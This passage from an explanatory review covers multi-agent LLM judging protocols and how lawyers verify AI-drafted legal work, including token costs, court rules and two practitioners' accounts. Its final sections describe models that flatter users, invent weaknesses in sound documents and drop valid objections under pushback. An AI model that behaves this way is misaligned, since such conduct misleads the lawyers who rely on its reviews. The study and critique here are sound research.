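| Method | Agreement with people | Average tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 2,800 |
| D3, parallel | 85.1% | 3,050 |
| D3, multi-round | 86.3% | 4,650 |

Moving from a single judge to the parallel protocol takes about 175 extra tokens for each percentage point gained, while moving from the parallel to the multi-round protocol takes about 1,330. Harrasse and colleagues recommend the parallel protocol as the default and the multi-round protocol for high-stakes or closely matched cases.

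The token counts look too low. The single judge used 850 tokens to compare two answers. Five jurors who each read the question, both answers and all the arguments should need at least five times that, or 4,250 tokens, which is more than the reported total for the parallel protocol. The counts may leave out much of the rereading, which was the largest expense in the memo example. The paper's dollar figures are no more reliable, since they imply a price of about $100 per million tokens, two and a half times the current price of output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2.

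The stopping rule used 40% fewer tokens than five fixed rounds would have. In 1,200 debates, 58% had stopped by the second round, and forcing debates to continue after the scores had settled changed only 6% of verdicts. However, settled scores show only that further argument has stopped changing the result, so the rule would also end a debate early if all the agents had quickly accepted the same mistake, as L-MAD's agents did with Article 136(2). The paper includes a proof that the score gap converges on the true difference between the answers, but the proof assumes that the average gap converges on that difference.

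An ablation suggests that most of D3's gain came from adding jurors. One juror without a persona agreed with people 72.5% of the time, the same as the single judge. Five jurors without personas agreed 81.3% of the time, and five with personas 85.1%. If the lone juror had read the advocates' arguments, they made no difference to its accuracy. If it had not, the 8.8-point gain from one juror to five combines the effect of the arguments with that of the four extra jurors.

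Personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as creative writing and role-play, but only 0.5 on coding, mathematics and factual questions. A legal panel might gain little from them, because whether clause 9 contains an exception is closer to a factual question.

### The verification-value paradox

For a law firm, the larger cost is the time its lawyers spend checking. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argued that whatever time AI saves a lawyer creates a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so that the net value is often negligible. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes the underlying calculation, which amounts to

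net value = efficiency gain − verification cost.

Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, gives two reasons why lawyers still have to spend a lot of time checking AI output. Language models reproduce patterns in text without any built-in link to whether the text is true, and users cannot see how a model reached its answer. Lawyers must also stand behind every statement they make to a court. More important documents need more careful checking because a mistake in them can do more harm.

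In a rough example from Above the Law, a model does legal research that would normally take a lawyer ten hours and returns 25 citations. The lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which could easily take eight hours, so the saving is two hours at best. These figures are guesses. Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis in the commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

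*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, objects that lawyers have always checked junior colleagues' memos and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. It also points out that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than other cases. A commenter answers that an invented case can take a long time to rule out, because the lawyer is searching for something that does not exist.

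The ten hours in the example presumably include reading the cases, so the calculation is the same even if checking is ordinary legal work. The two sides disagree about how long each task takes, and neither measured it. Better models have not clearly reduced the burden of checking. Liu and colleagues found no consistent fall in the rate of false citations across eight generations of ChatGPT, while courts now receive more filings with more citations in each.

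According to Above the Law, Yuvaraj also thinks that automated checking does not remove the cost, because the checker may have the same two flaws as the drafter. That worry is fair for a panel of roles played by one model, but less convincing for an ordinary database search, which can confirm that a case exists without a language model.

### What lawyers must check themselves

A panel can save a lawyer's time only if the lawyer is allowed to check some passages less thoroughly. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the rules and guidance that apply to lawyers in New York. The most flexible is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in 2024. The amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task, and it allows less when earlier testing of the tool gives the lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

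In March 2026, New York's courts adopted a stricter model rule that individual judges may choose to apply. Anyone who files a document prepared with AI must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The signature on the filing certifies that the review took place, and the court can impose sanctions if it did not. The New York City Bar Association advised lawyers in 2024 to supplement AI research with human research.

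These texts place the duty on the person who signs. A review by the model that wrote the draft would be hard to call independent, particularly since roles played by one model often make the same mistakes. The quoted wording does not settle whether a database search confirming every citation would be enough to show that the cases exist. Either way, a lawyer could use the panel's comments to decide where to begin checking.

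A written procedure does not guarantee a good check. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed invented material anyway. Williams argues that courts and bar associations have turned to policies, training and checklists because they lack evidence about how often the tools fail. A transcript of a model's comments as a lawyer, an investigator and a member of the public could have the same weakness, because it would show that a review took place but not whether it worked.

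### Whether a panel can direct a lawyer's attention

The best reply to Yuvaraj is that a review could show the lawyer which passages need the closest reading. In the earlier example of a brief with 20 citations, two of them false, checking every citation would take five hours if each took 15 minutes. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, GPT-5 with search tools would flag about nine citations, including on average 1.7 of the two false ones. A lawyer who checked only those nine would finish in just over two hours but miss about one false citation in every three briefs. With Claude Code, the lawyer would finish in about 35 minutes but miss about two false citations in every three briefs. A firm might accept that risk for an internal memo, but it would be serious in a court filing.

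A panel's flags are useful only if someone has measured the errors in the passages it did not flag. According to Williams, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at each kind of task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. Results for one task may not carry over to another. A lawyer who has tested a tool on summaries of short documents has learned little about how well it argues from long ones. The provider may also change the model after the test.

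Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the draft shows what is missing. If a draft leaves out the leading case, Williams concludes, the only way to find the omission is to do the work again. This is closer to the truth for legal research, where the missing authority could be in any of thousands of decisions, but it is too pessimistic for a closed file such as a single contract, which a reviewer can compare with the draft clause by clause.

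The model's own confidence cannot safely replace this evidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports high-confidence error rates of up to 31.7% on questions of Indian law, and particular difficulty with recent changes to statutes. Looking for disagreement between agents also misses errors, since most of L-MAD's wrong answers were unanimous.

A convincing trial would give lawyers memos with known errors and randomly assign each lawyer to one of three conditions: the memo alone, the memo with flags from a plain reviewer, or the memo with flags from a panel given the same number of calls. It would record each lawyer's time and count the errors left in flagged and unflagged passages separately. The unflagged passages matter because lawyers may read them less carefully than they would without flags, in which case the review could save time but let more errors through.

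### Two lawyers' accounts

The following two accounts are practitioners' descriptions of their own use of AI critics, not measurements. In *ChatGPT's Surprising Ability to Split into Multiple Virtual Entities*, published in June 2024, the American lawyer Ralph Losey described a customised version of ChatGPT that plays a panel of experts in a single chat. The user states a problem and picks four experts from ten suggestions, and a devil's advocate always joins them. The experts give opening remarks, respond to one another, identify points of agreement and write a joint answer. The devil's advocate then summarises the answer and its difficulties, and the user can ask questions.

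Losey wrote that hundreds of tests of the panel produced no hallucinations and only occasional minor errors. He and a few volunteers ran the tests, and he did not list the questions or give a scoring method or error count. He still told lawyers to verify the output, and he considered a panel of human experts better when one was available. The design takes little computing because one model can write several experts' parts in the same reply, but it then writes each part with the earlier ones in view, which makes the experts more likely to agree. The panel also answers questions instead of reviewing a finished draft.

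Losey made the devil's advocate compulsory to counter the model's tendency to please the user. Two years later, Yule Guttenbeil, who runs a law firm, described the opposite problem in *Hallucinated scepticism* (2026). He gives AI tools his strongest documents and asks them to attack the arguments. Almost every time, he writes, the first response invents weaknesses, including points that the document has already answered or that the same response has just praised as strengths.

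Guttenbeil usually needs three to five rounds of objections before the criticism becomes useful. If reading and answering each response took ten minutes, a lawyer would spend 30 to 50 minutes on one document. Guttenbeil finds the invented weaknesses irritating for himself, because he knows what his documents contain. Someone without that knowledge might reject a sound contract or prolong a negotiation over a fault that doesn't exist. Somebody has to read the document to detect an invented weakness, whereas a database search can expose an invented case.

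Guttenbeil is judging criticism of his own work, so he may dismiss some fair objections. He also treats the model's concessions as evidence that it invented the weaknesses. Suttle and Lillis found that some models readily abandon a position when a user argues against it, so the model may also be withdrawing valid objections.

Guttenbeil's remedies are easy to add to the prompts of a reviewing panel. He tells the model that finding no real weakness is an acceptable answer, makes it quote the passage it is criticising, and asks it to check whether the document already addresses the point. He also asks for a neutral summary first, because a model that cannot summarise the text accurately is unlikely to criticise it well. He says these steps help but do not make the first response reliable. He still uses AI as a critic because human experts are seldom free to read his drafts before he needs them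 back.
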